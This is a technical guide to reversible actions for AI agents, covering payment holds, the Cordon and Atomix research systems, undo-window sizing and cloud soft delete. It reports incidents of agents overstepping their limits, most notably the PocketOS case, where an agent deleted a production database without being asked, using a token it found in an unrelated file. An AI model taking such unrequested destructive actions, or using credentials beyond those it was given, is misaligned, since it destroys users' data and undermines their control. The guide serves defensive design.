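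A void still isn't exact restoration, because the customer's bank has already set the $400 aside. The customer may have seen the pending charge, or had another payment declined because of it. Stripe notes that releasing an authorisation isn't always instantaneous. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, an authorisation therefore looks more like R2 than R1. A hold in the merchant's own queue avoids these problems because the bank hasn't received the charge yet, but the merchant doesn't find out whether the card will be accepted until it releases the charge.

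### Cancelling an order

An agent that buys things for a user doesn't control when the shop captures the payment, and it depends on the shop's cancellation rules, which vary by seller and product. A shop may stop accepting cancellations before the parcel leaves, for example when its warehouse starts packing. If an agent orders 500 printer cartridges when the office needs 50, and the shop allows cancellation "before shipment", there could be two days to cancel the order or only ten minutes.

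The ordering tool should read the order's current status from the seller and distinguish a cancellation that takes effect immediately from a request that the seller may refuse. If the seller offers no dependable cancellation window, the buyer can hold the order in its own queue before placing it.

Orders on a stock exchange leave even less time. A market order buys or sells at the best available price. During trading hours, an order for a heavily traded share can fill in a fraction of a second, so even if the broker offers a cancel command, the trade will usually be complete before anyone can use it. There may be more time to cancel a market order placed overnight, because it may wait until the exchange opens. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, so it may sit unfilled for hours, but it can also fill at any moment. It is therefore safest to hold an order before it goes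 to the broker.

### When a cancellation and the execution cross

Once a request has left the team's systems, the action can complete while its cancellation is still on the way. In the following timeline of the mistaken $400 charge, the times are invented, but the outcomes follow Stripe's rules. The release service is about to capture the payment when a reviewer notices the mistake.

| Time | On the merchant's side | At Stripe |
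|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.00 | The release service sends the capture request | The payment is authorised |
| 14:00:00.05 | The reviewer presses Cancel, and the cancel request leaves | The payment is still authorised |
| 14:00:00.12 | Both requests are awaiting replies | The capture request arrives, and Stripe collects the $400 |
| 14:00:00.17 | Both requests are awaiting replies | The cancel request arrives, and Stripe rejects it because the payment has succeeded |
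| 14:00:00.25 | The reviewer's screen shows that the cancellation failed | The payment is complete |

The payment could still be cancelled when the reviewer pressed Cancel, but the capture request reached Stripe first. If the screen had changed to "cancelled" as soon as the reviewer pressed the button, the reviewer would have wrongly believed that the customer still had the money. If the cancel request had arrived first, Stripe would have cancelled the payment and the capture request would have failed, since later operations on a cancelled payment return an error, according to Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent*. The outcome depends on which request Stripe handles first, and the merchant learns it only from Stripe's replies.

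A cancel tool needs a separate status such as "cancellation requested", which changes to "cancelled" only when the other side confirms it. If no reply comes, the outcome is unknown, and the tool should check the payment's status before reporting it as cancelled.

A cancellation can also succeed only in part. Suppose an agent places a limit order to buy 100 shares and someone cancels it after 60 have traded. The exchange can cancel the other 40, but the user still owns 60 shares. The tool should report both numbers, because "order cancelled" would suggest that the user bought nothing.

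### Cordon: holding the effects of a whole task

A queue that checks each message separately can miss a mistake that builds up over several calls. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret API key, summarises them, writes a note about the fix and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is normal, but together they could put information derived from the key into Slack. To prevent this, Cordon holds everything until it can check the whole task.

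Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and handles a task as follows:

1. It sends file changes to a shadow copy of the project. The agent can read its own edits there, while the real files stay as they were.
2. It puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, any approval and whether Cordon has released it.
3. It records which results the agent used to produce later ones. The summary stays linked to the logs even if it no longer contains the exact text of the key.
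4. Before releasing anything, it checks the files, the outbox and these links together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the deployment's policy.
5. If the task passes, Cordon moves the changes into the real project and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

Some tasks need a person's approval at the checking stage. Each approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time, so permission to post one Slack message doesn't extend to the next. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a similar rule for data-analysis agents, under which effects become visible only after validation succeeds.

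These protections apply only to calls that pass through Cordon. It either rejects tools whose effects it can't identify or records them as violations. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

#### Results on 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting too many files. An unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45 workflows, while Cordon intercepted it each time before it took effect. Adapters that imitated existing defences, including sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards.

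The comparison is weaker than it looks because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapters. In tests of this kind, the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The result shows that Cordon can enforce its own rules across several steps, but it provides little evidence about risks its designers didn't think of.

It also isn't evidence that Cordon reduces approvals. When the test setup approved every request, the 45 workflows needed 45 approvals, and mean task time rose by 22.7%, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the checks interrupted those tasks, which a team would need to know to estimate the time saved.

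Cordon's reported median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds applies only to local files, not to messages that have already left the outbox. It comes from 15 trials of five scripted failures, with no language model running. Cordon is fast here because the unwanted changes are still in the shadow copy and it only has to discard them. The task could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any trial.

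### Atomix: different rules for different effects

Holding every outward action until the end is difficult when a later step needs a real result from an earlier one, such as a booking reference. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets some outward actions run immediately if they can be reversed. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix groups these actions into a transaction, which either commits, making all its effects final, or aborts.

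| Type of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Atomix stores the change and acknowledges it | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Reversible outside effect | A hotel reservation | The tool runs and returns the real result | Atomix accepts the reservation as final | Atomix cancels the reservation |
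| Irreversible | A confirmation email | Atomix holds the call and replies that it is queued | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependency and discards the email. The agent gets real booking references, but the hotel sees a reservation that may later be cancelled. Mohammadi and colleagues also count a booking with a cancellation fee as reversible. Such a booking is R2 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, so Atomix's "reversible" label doesn't guarantee exact restoration.

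#### When a transaction may commit

Several agents may work on the same booking or order, so Atomix has to make sure that earlier work has finished before it commits later work. It gives each transaction a number, called an epoch, that records its place in the sequence. When the agent has finished a group of actions, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, and nobody can add anything to it. Atomix then applies this test:

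*frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* in *R*(*T*)

Here *R*(*T*) is everything that transaction *T* read or may change, and *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among those reads and changes. Each resource has a frontier, a number that marks how far work on it has progressed. The coordinating program may raise a frontier to *e* only after every transaction on that resource with an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted.

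Suppose one agent is changing the delivery address on an order at epoch 7, while another is preparing to cancel the same order at epoch 9. The cancellation can't commit until the order's frontier reaches 9, which can't happen until the address change has finished. Work on other orders continues in the meantime.

The second agent can pass the test with an outdated plan, because it made the plan before the address changed. To catch this, Atomix keeps a version number for each resource and compares it with the version the agent read. If the order has moved from version 3 to version 4, Atomix aborts the cancellation and retries it with the new information. A team can also add its own final check, which would be a natural place for human approval.

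In a simulation with four agents cancelling and changing the same order, locking the order separately for each call left an average of 4.91 conflicts per run. Atomix had none in 100 runs. A lock around the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

#### Results under injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues also deliberately made tool calls fail while an agent handled simulated retail tasks. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no stray or duplicate effects. When each call had a 30% chance of a fault, the agent succeeded cleanly on 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with Atomix, and on 0% to 7% with most of the alternatives. But restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work gave 16 clean successes, so Atomix had no clear advantage over that method in this test.

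The most revealing fault was the loss of a tool's reply after the tool had acted, which is much like losing the reply to a cancel request. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected only this fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix reached 63%, checkpoint replay 57%, and the other methods between 20% and 43%.

The difference from checkpoint replay was much larger for email. The researchers made 500 attempts to send messages that should not have gone out, for example because a step had failed or the agent had acted on old information. They also tested 500 valid messages, which every method delivered.

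| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Compensation after the event | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool given the wrong effect type | 300 |

Checkpoint replay failed because repeating the work could send the email again. Atomix and two other methods that hold messages back sent no unwanted emails, so the hold seems to matter more than the rest of Atomix's design. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix needs less code for each tool. They wrote all the alternatives themselves within a common test program, so the results compare methods, not commercial products.

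The last row matters most to a reviewer. When someone had labelled the email tool incorrectly, the same software let 60% of the invalid messages through because it never held them. A team that builds a hold should check each tool's label as carefully as it checks the queue.

Atomix also can't guarantee that several irreversible actions happen together. If it has to email a customer and a supplier, the first message may go out before the second fails. It retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which message went out.

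### What a hold costs

A held action has no result yet, but later steps may need one. For example, an agent can't put a courier's tracking number in an email if the courier booking is still in the queue. The team can let the booking run first if it can be cancelled, or leave a blank in the email for the release service to fill. Filling the blank changes the email after it has been checked, so the service should insert only the tracking number.

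The tool should return a status showing that the message is queued and has not been sent, with an identifier that the agent can use to cancel it. If the tool returns a plain "success", the agent may tell the user that the client has received the quote. If a reviewer cancels the message after the agent has finished, someone also needs to tell the agent or the user.

Prices and stock can change during a hold. If an agent orders 20 laptops at $900 each and the price rises to $950 before release, the order costs $1,000 more than when the reviewer checked it. The release service can check the price and stock again and send the order to the approval gate if either is outside a set limit. Atomix's version check wouldn't catch this by itself, because it only counts changes made through Atomix, and the supplier sets its prices elsewhere. Messages can also go out of date during a hold, for example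 when a customer pays an invoice while a reminder about it is in the queue.

Holding one action can also delay others. In Atomix, an agent that stops responding can block later work on the same order until the coordinating program stops waiting for it. A long card authorisation makes part of the customer's money or credit unavailable, even if the merchant never captures the payment.

Some messages are too urgent to hold for long enough that someone could cancel them. An alert about a failing server loses much of its value after ten minutes, and a login code may have expired by then. If the agent could mark messages as urgent, it could bypass the hold. A separate alert tool is safer if it can send only fixed wording to a fixed list of colleagues. Other urgent messages can go straight to the approval gate, where a person can read them and release them at once.

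## How long the undo window has to be

A trash folder or a hold helps only if someone finds the mistake before the undo window closes. That person then has to decide what to do and carry out the restore, so the window is long enough for a given mistake if

*time to notice* + *time to decide* + *time to restore* ≤ *undo window*

The undo window starts when the agent makes the tool call. Deciding whether to undo the action can take hours if the person who notices it has to find the data's owner or check whether anyone has changed related files since. Restoring one file may take seconds, but a bulk restore has to finish before the purge reaches the last file. For a held email or payment, cancelling takes the place of restoring.

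### A deletion on Friday evening

Suppose an agent deletes a client's folder at 18:00 on Friday, and the undo window is 48 hours, as it is on the hosting platform Railway. The system purges the folder at 18:00 on Sunday. When someone looks for it at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion, they can't recover it.

If an agent makes a mistake at 18:00 on Friday, a three-day undo window gives someone who returns at 09:00 on Monday nine hours to decide whether to undo it and to do so. The same window would be too short over a long weekend, because someone who returns at 09:00 on Tuesday finds the mistake after 87 hours. The window therefore has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is working, which for some offices is the Christmas break.

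People appear to recover less data at weekends. Backblaze's *Six Billion Files Restored and Counting* reports that the backup company's customers made 15.8% of their restores on Thursdays and 11.2% on Saturdays, where an even spread would be 14.3% a day. The difference is modest, but it is probably larger for a company's shared files, because many of Backblaze's customers are backing up personal computers.

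### Estimating how many mistakes the window misses

A team also needs to know how often a window will be too short. The inputs here are invented. Suppose noticing a mistake takes 24 hours on average and follows an exponential distribution, which means that an unnoticed mistake is just as likely to come to light in the next hour whether it is a day old or a month old. Deciding and restoring together always take 6 hours. With a window of *W* hours, someone has to notice within *W* − 6 hours, so the share of mistakes lost is

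*P*(lost) = e^(−(*W* − 6)/24)

With a 48-hour window, the loss rate is e^(−1.75), or about 17%. With a 7-day (168-hour) window, it is e^(−6.75), or about 0.1%. The team can rearrange the formula to find the window for a chosen loss rate *p*, which is *W* = 6 + 24 × ln(1/*p*). To lose no more than 1% of mistakes, the team needs a window of about 117 hours, or just under five days.

The residual loss depends partly on the loss rate and is one factor in deciding whether a lower tier is justified. Overestimating how quickly people notice mistakes will therefore make the lower tier look safer than it is.

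### Mistakes that surface late

The exponential distribution underestimates how long people take to notice mistakes in records they seldom open. Suppose people notice 95% of the agent's mistakes as quickly as before, but the other 5% affect tax records that nobody reads until the end of the year. The time to notice one of those is equally likely to be anything from zero to 365 days.

| Undo window | Share lost if every mistake follows the 24-hour average | Share lost if 5% affect year-end records |
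|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 17% | 21% |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 30 days | Practically none | 4.6% |
| 90 days | Practically none | 3.8% |

Extending the window from 7 days to 90 makes little difference here, because almost all the remaining losses are year-end records. Only a window of about a year would save them all. It may be better to keep the approval gate for those records and use a shorter window for everything else.

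Delays this long do happen. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, describes a study of 19 recovery efforts. In the hardest cases, faulty software gradually corrupted or deleted data, and people discovered the damage weeks to months after the software went live.

One of Google's examples shows how the three parts of the condition add up. On 6 February 2012, a new version of Google Music's deletion program began removing references to audio tracks that users had not deleted. The first complaint arrived on 6 March, 29 days later. An engineer found a missing reference the next day, and on 8 March a count showed that about 600,000 references were gone, affecting 21,000 users. Google had tape backups of 436,223 tracks and restored them by 13 March, 36 days after the program first ran. A 30-day undo window for the references removed in that first run would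 have closed on 7 March, before anyone knew which ones to restore.

The restore also took longer than the two days the team had estimated. A vendor left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery, and an unrelated fault then occupied the Google Music team for two days. A restore from a trash folder would be much faster, but people can still be busy with something else when someone discovers the mistake.

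Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common soft-delete periods. It says the case for going beyond 60 days may not be strong, because most hijacked accounts and data problems are reported or detected by then. That is reasonable for a consumer product, where millions of people will notice a missing email or song. But when an agent tidies a company archive, it may be months before anyone checks its work.

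### Windows at common services

Undo windows range from a few seconds to no fixed limit. The Gmail default below comes from Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The storage periods come mainly from Google Cloud and Microsoft documentation and from Backblaze's *Locating Deleted or Previous Versions of Files for Restore*. The Stripe and Amazon S3 rows follow the rules described in earlier sections.

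| Service | Default | Maximum | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail Undo Send | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | The user |
| Stripe authorisation, for an online Visa payment that the customer starts | 7 days | 30 days for some yen payments in Japan | Stripe and the card network |
| Google Cloud Storage soft delete | 7 days | 90 days | Anyone with permission to update the bucket |
| Azure Blob Storage soft delete | 7 days for containers, if someone made the storage account in the web portal; varies for single files | 365 days for single files | Whoever manages the storage account |
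| Backblaze computer backup | 30 days | Longer with Extended Version History | The account holder |
| SharePoint recycle bins | 93 days | Longer under a retention policy | The organisation's administrator |
| SharePoint backup after permanent deletion | 14 days | 14 days | Microsoft |
| Old versions in Amazon S3 | No limit | No limit | Anyone who can change the bucket's lifecycle rules |

According to Cloudaware, a cloud management company, Azure's soft delete for single files, which Azure calls blobs, is on by default in storage accounts created through the web portal but off in those created with Microsoft's command-line tools. An agent or script that sets up its own storage will probably use the command line, so it may have no undo window.

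Google Cloud and Azure both apply a new retention period only to later deletions, so changing the setting can't shorten or lengthen the window for a file already in soft delete. Someone who needs more time to investigate should restore the file first. An agent could still switch soft delete off and then delete files permanently. Preventing this in Google Cloud means withholding the `storage.buckets.update` permission, which the agent would need to manage soft-delete policies.

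Waghmare and Sufi allow a tool's record to include an undo window, but their experiments did not cover what happens when retention expires. A reviewer should therefore compare the recorded window with the live retention setting, and do so again whenever the storage changes.

### What ends a window early

The stated period may not apply to the call the agent makes. In SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files within an organisation, a file that a person deletes in the browser goes to a recycle bin for 93 days. A program can either "recycle" a file, which does the same, or "delete" it. According to Microsoft, the delete call purges the file immediately without sending it to a recycle bin, so an agent that uses this call does not get the 93-day undo window.

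The 14-day backup is a poor substitute because an administrator has to ask Microsoft to restore from it. Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin* says the company can restore only an entire site collection, not specific files. Recovery that depends on another person and an outside company belongs in R3.

A full recycle bin can also shorten the window. When someone empties a site's recycle bin, SharePoint moves the files to a second bin that covers the whole site collection. The second bin can hold twice the site collection's storage quota. When it is full, SharePoint purges the oldest items, even if their 93 days have not passed. An agent doing a large clean-up could therefore cause SharePoint to purge files that the agent had earlier deleted by mistake.

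Administrators can end the undo window early by deleting items from SharePoint's second bin, which purges them immediately. They may also end it unintentionally with a lifecycle rule. Microsoft suggests using such rules to save money by deleting old file versions in Azure, but a rule written only to cut storage costs can purge versions that the agent's lower tier depends on. Google Cloud avoids part of this problem because its lifecycle rules don't affect files already in soft delete.

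Deleting an account or project can also remove the soft-deleted data inside it. Google Cloud can't restore soft-deleted files after someone deletes the project that contains them, and Azure's soft delete doesn't protect against deletion of the storage account. Both providers offer a lock that prevents these deletions, which Google Cloud calls a lien. Cloud projects managed by an agent need such a lock even if every bucket has a 90-day undo window.

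Overwriting can also make a deleted file unrecoverable. Azure stores files as several types of blob. If an agent deletes a file and then uploads a different type of blob under the same name, Azure permanently erases the soft-deleted data unless versioning is also on. An agent might do this while trying to repair its own mistake, so its instructions should require it to restore a missing file before creating a new one.

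### What limits a longer window

The law may require an organisation to erase personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right in many situations to have a company erase their data without undue delay. A file in a recycle bin is still stored, so moving it there doesn't erase it.

Retention periods can also run one after another. A SharePoint file can spend 93 days in the recycle bins and another 14 in Microsoft's backups, 107 days in total. Actian's *Data Storage and Retention* describes a data platform that keeps deleted data for at least 35 days by default and runs on cloud storage with its own seven-day retention period. A team that promises to erase data within 30 days has to add up the retention periods of every layer, including any saved copies of earlier state.

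Purging data faster also has risks. Google Music's developers sped up the program that removed tracks users had deleted, so that it could keep meeting the company's privacy requirements. Their changes made two stages of the program more likely to get out of sync and delete the wrong data. Giving erasure requests their own path through the approval gate is safer than shortening the window for every file.

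Data that people believe is gone can still cause harm if someone finds it. Google says administrators can access soft-deleted data for purposes such as legal discovery, and an intruder with an administrator's password might reach it too. Rutgers' computing staff once limited file snapshots and backups to nine weeks, citing a new law on public access to government records. Presumably they were concerned that people could request any records the university still held.

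The cost of keeping deleted data rises in proportion to the length of the window. Azure and Google Cloud both charge for soft-deleted data, Azure at the same rate as active data. If an agent deletes 20 GB a day, a 7-day window holds about 140 GB and a 90-day window about 1,800 GB. Google Cloud suggests keeping temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off, which makes a longer window affordable for everything else.

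Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, switched off Google Cloud's soft delete for its customers' backup buckets. It already kept backups for seven days and considered the extra charge unnecessary. This saves money, but a backup deleted by mistake has no undo window.

Keeping fewer copies as they get older covers long delays with less storage. MIT CSAIL's *Restore Requests* describes a computer science laboratory that keeps nightly tapes for a week, weekly tapes for a month and monthly tapes indefinitely. If someone notices a deletion after three days, the staff can restore the file from the night before it disappeared. After three months, the nearest copy could be several weeks older than the deletion, and a file that existed only between two monthly tapes would be lost. Only the recent copies come close to the exact restoration that R1 requires, so the undo window for a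 lower tier should count only the period when the last state before the call is still available.

### Retention locks

A retention lock, such as Amazon S3's Object Lock, prevents anyone from permanently deleting data until a set period has passed. Google Cloud has similar features called Bucket Lock and Object Retention Lock. A lock protects the undo window against a careless administrator or an agent with too many permissions.

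A strict lock also blocks deletions that ought to happen. Suppose an agent saves a customer's passport scan in a bucket with a seven-year lock. If the customer asks for its removal a week later, the company may be unable to comply, and the company has to pay for storage for the full seven years. Google Cloud's soft-delete period begins only after the locked file is deleted, which delays the erasure further.

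Locks therefore suit records that the organisation must keep anyway, such as signed contracts. For other data, the lock should last no longer than the undo window the team needs, and that window should fit within the deadline for erasing personal data. Google Cloud's soft delete already works like a short lock, because nobody can permanently delete a single file during the retention period. A seven-day period may be enough protection without a separate lock.

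### Watching the window

If nobody checks what the agent deleted, a 90-day window only postpones the loss by 90 days. How soon someone notices a mistake depends on who is checking, so a team that lowers an action's approval tier should also decide who will check and how often.

The simplest measure is to notify the data's owner when the agent acts. The notice should name the affected files, say when the window closes and include a link that restores them. Notices work best for rare or large changes, since someone who receives fifty a day will soon stop reading them. Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion* describes a useful addition, a later reminder. After a user is deleted, their manager receives an email about the user's files, then a reminder seven days before the retention period ends. After that period, the files spend another 93 days in a recycle bin.

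For routine changes, a daily digest can list everything the agent deleted or overwrote, with the items closest to expiry at the top. Someone who knows the files should read it, because a system operator may not recognise that one of forty stale-looking drafts is a signed contract. If the undo window closes over the weekend, a digest sent on Friday evening helps only if someone is on duty to read it.

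A team that runs its own purge job can make the job wait until someone has opened the digest. In the weekend case, the folder would still be there on Monday. The wait needs an upper limit so that the team doesn't keep personal data past its erasure deadline if nobody opens the digest, and the team should get a warning before that limit.

Automatic checks on volume can catch large mistakes within minutes. Google suggests an alert when total deletions across all users exceed an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile. If an agent service deletes no more than 400 files on 95% of days, the alert would go off above 4,000. Google prefers the total because individual users' deletion rates vary too much. But a total can hide one small team losing all its files, so it makes sense to also check the share of each folder or table that a run removes. Another Google chapter describes a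 job for cleaning up inactive accounts that could remove every user's data if one selection value were wrong. A limit on the percentage of records changed would stop such a deletion.

A volume check would miss the contract, because deleting forty files is normal for a clean-up. Finding the deleted contract requires a content check, such as a program that looks for live records that refer to deleted files. If the client's entry in a sales database still links to the contract, the program will find the broken link. Google Drive runs a similar check that compares folder listings with the files' contents, and in 2013 it allowed engineers to handle a potential emergency as a routine repair. Google advises checking only for problems that would be devastating to users, because engineers tend to abandon checks that fail after harmless changes.

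According to InfoQ (2025), Netflix's deletion platform keeps a history of deletions and allows recovery within 30 days. Its audit jobs find data that is ready for deletion, and its validation jobs verify the data marked for removal.

In the invented example with year-end records, a daily check for broken links could help more than a longer window. Suppose the check catches 80% of the mistakes in those records within a day. With a 7-day window, adding the check cuts the share of all mistakes that can't be undone from 5.0% to about 1.1%. Extending the window to 90 days without the check cuts it only to 3.8%. The benefit depends on the 80% figure, which a team can estimate by deleting some test records and counting how many of the deletions the check catches.

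The window also has to be longer than the time a check takes to cover all the data. Most of Gmail's checks run daily, but Google splits the largest one into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part each day. With a seven-day window, a deletion could become permanent before that check reached it.

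## Cascading deletions, shared backups and unprotected routes

A long undo window doesn't help if the agent can reach the same data through a route without one, or if the deletion also deletes the backups. Both happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses.

### The PocketOS deletion

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. He was using Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, for a routine task in staging, the test copy of his system. By his account, it went as follows:

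1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent one request to the programming interface (API) of Railway, which hosted the database. The request named a volume that held the production database, the live one that customers used.
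4. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume's backups disappeared along with it.

Crane says this took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them, but that rule didn't mention volumes, and nothing enforced it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one is plausible.

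The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, although reports disagree about the date. wowhow, in *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds*, puts it on Saturday 25 April, which is when Crane published his post, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. In the post, Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, and called 23 April the day before the incident.

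### Railway's account and the recovery

Railway responded a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of its developer relations staff. The two accounts agree about the request that deleted the volume but differ on the circumstances.

| | Crane, on 25 April | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token has full authority, and nothing warned him of this | This token covered the whole account. Narrower ones existed, but the creation process didn't make the choice obvious |
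| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | The deletion cascaded and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard |
| Other copies | The newest usable backup was three months old | Railway also keeps "disaster backups" offsite, whether or not a customer sets up backups |
| The data | Three months of records were gone | Railway recovered the database |

Crane wrote before Railway had finished investigating. On 27 April he confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Some summaries still give the earlier version, such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which records a significant data loss.

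It is less clear what happened to the ordinary backups. Abdelwahab's wording suggests that they still existed out of view. However, he also says that Railway fixed the problem by delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the old route did delete them. He doesn't explicitly say that the recovery used the offsite copies, although 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* links the recovery to them.

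Whichever copy Railway used, PocketOS couldn't restore the data without Railway's help, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, the deletion is therefore R3 at best, even though Railway eventually restored the data.

Another customer had run into the same gap eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume through the API on 13 April. The thread doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard and that the API deleted volumes permanently. The employee didn't offer a copy from the disaster backups. A provider's emergency copies are worth asking for after an accident, but a team can't lower a tier because of them unless the provider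 has promised to restore from them.

### Making every route recoverable

Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion and received an email with a restoration link. That would have been plenty of time for Crane, who alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the agent used a route that didn't have this window. The lower approval tier is justified only if the data stays recoverable on every route the agent can use.

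*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab wrote before the incident, includes simplified code that shows how such a gap can arise. The deletion function deletes the volume immediately unless it receives the user's identity, an identifier for the set of changes and a flag that asks for a delay. Code written for an older route can easily omit one of these. It would be safer to delay the deletion or return an error when a request is incomplete, and to allow immediate deletion only through a separate call in a higher tier.

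Railway has since closed the API gap. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, says that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour window as the dashboard. But there are other ways to lose the same data:

| How the data is lost | Undo window before the change | Undo window after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the volume in the dashboard | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Deleting the volume through the API | None | 48 hours |
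| Wiping the volume's contents | None | None |
| Dropping tables inside the database | None, unless the customer had set up backups | None, unless the customer has set up backups |

The last two rows come partly from customers who lost data after the PocketOS incident. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the customer had replaced a database volume on 7 May. The reply said that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a single SQL command had removed a whole group of tables. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The reply said that Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion, whereas this was a valid command inside a working database.

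An agent with the database password can send that SQL command as easily as it can call the API. A team that read the changelog and lowered the tier for "deleting the database" would have accounted for only one way to delete it.

Some destructive actions don't look like deletions. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, relays a developer's Reddit post about an agent running Claude Opus 5 that was working on a personal website in July. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database for this, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the address of the live database, hosted on Supabase. Prisma reset all 22 tables. A reviewer who searched a list of commands for the word "delete" would have missed this one. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other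 sources, but the account is secondhand and gives little detail about the recovery.

The most reliable way to cover several routes is to put the protection in a layer they all pass through, as S3 versioning does for ordinary deletes. Without a shared layer, each route needs the same protection. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes a computer vision platform that offers deletion and restoration through its dashboard, API, Python library and command-line tool.

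If a route can't be made recoverable, the agent should have no credential for it, including any it could find on its own. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. If that token had been limited to the staging environment, the request would probably have failed, because the volume belonged to production.

Adding a recovery window can also confuse whoever calls the delete tool. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon reported that deletions weren't working, having repeated the command and still seen the volumes in the list. The volumes were in their 48-hour window. An agent could make the same mistake and then try something more drastic, such as wiping the volume. The delete tool should therefore return a message that the volume is scheduled for deletion, with the time of the purge.

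### Backups that disappear with their source

A recovery copy must not depend on what the agent might delete. Railway's *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the feature's known limitations. Well before the PocketOS incident, a customer, tlonny, asked for a way around this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* because they were afraid of wiping the production volume by mistake.

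The dependence probably follows from how Railway makes these backups, which it describes as copy-on-write. Abdelwahab's earlier post says that deleting a volume ends with a recursive ZFS "destroy" command. That command also removes a file system's snapshots, so if Railway's backups are ZFS snapshots, as both descriptions suggest, deleting a volume erases them too. The backups are still useful when an agent damages files or rows inside the volume, but not when it deletes the volume.

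Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only offsite dumps (exported copies of the database) survive the deletion of a volume or project. It suggests a nightly job that uploads a dump to a separate storage bucket, but its instructions create the bucket and store its keys inside the same project. An agent with an account-wide token might be able to reach all of it. The guide also mentions using a store outside Railway, which is the better choice here, especially if the job's key can add files but not delete them.

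Other providers have separated backups from their source more directly. At ScyllaDB, which runs databases in the cloud, deleting a cluster used to delete all its nightly backups. The company now keeps them for one day by default, and the caller can use the deletion request to set a period of up to 60 days, or 0 to turn retention off. Whether the deletion is recoverable therefore depends on one argument, which the tier rule has to take into account. Even with the one-day default, the backups of a cluster deleted on a Friday would be gone by Monday. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes backup vaults with an optional minimum retention period, which is harder to bypass with a careless request.

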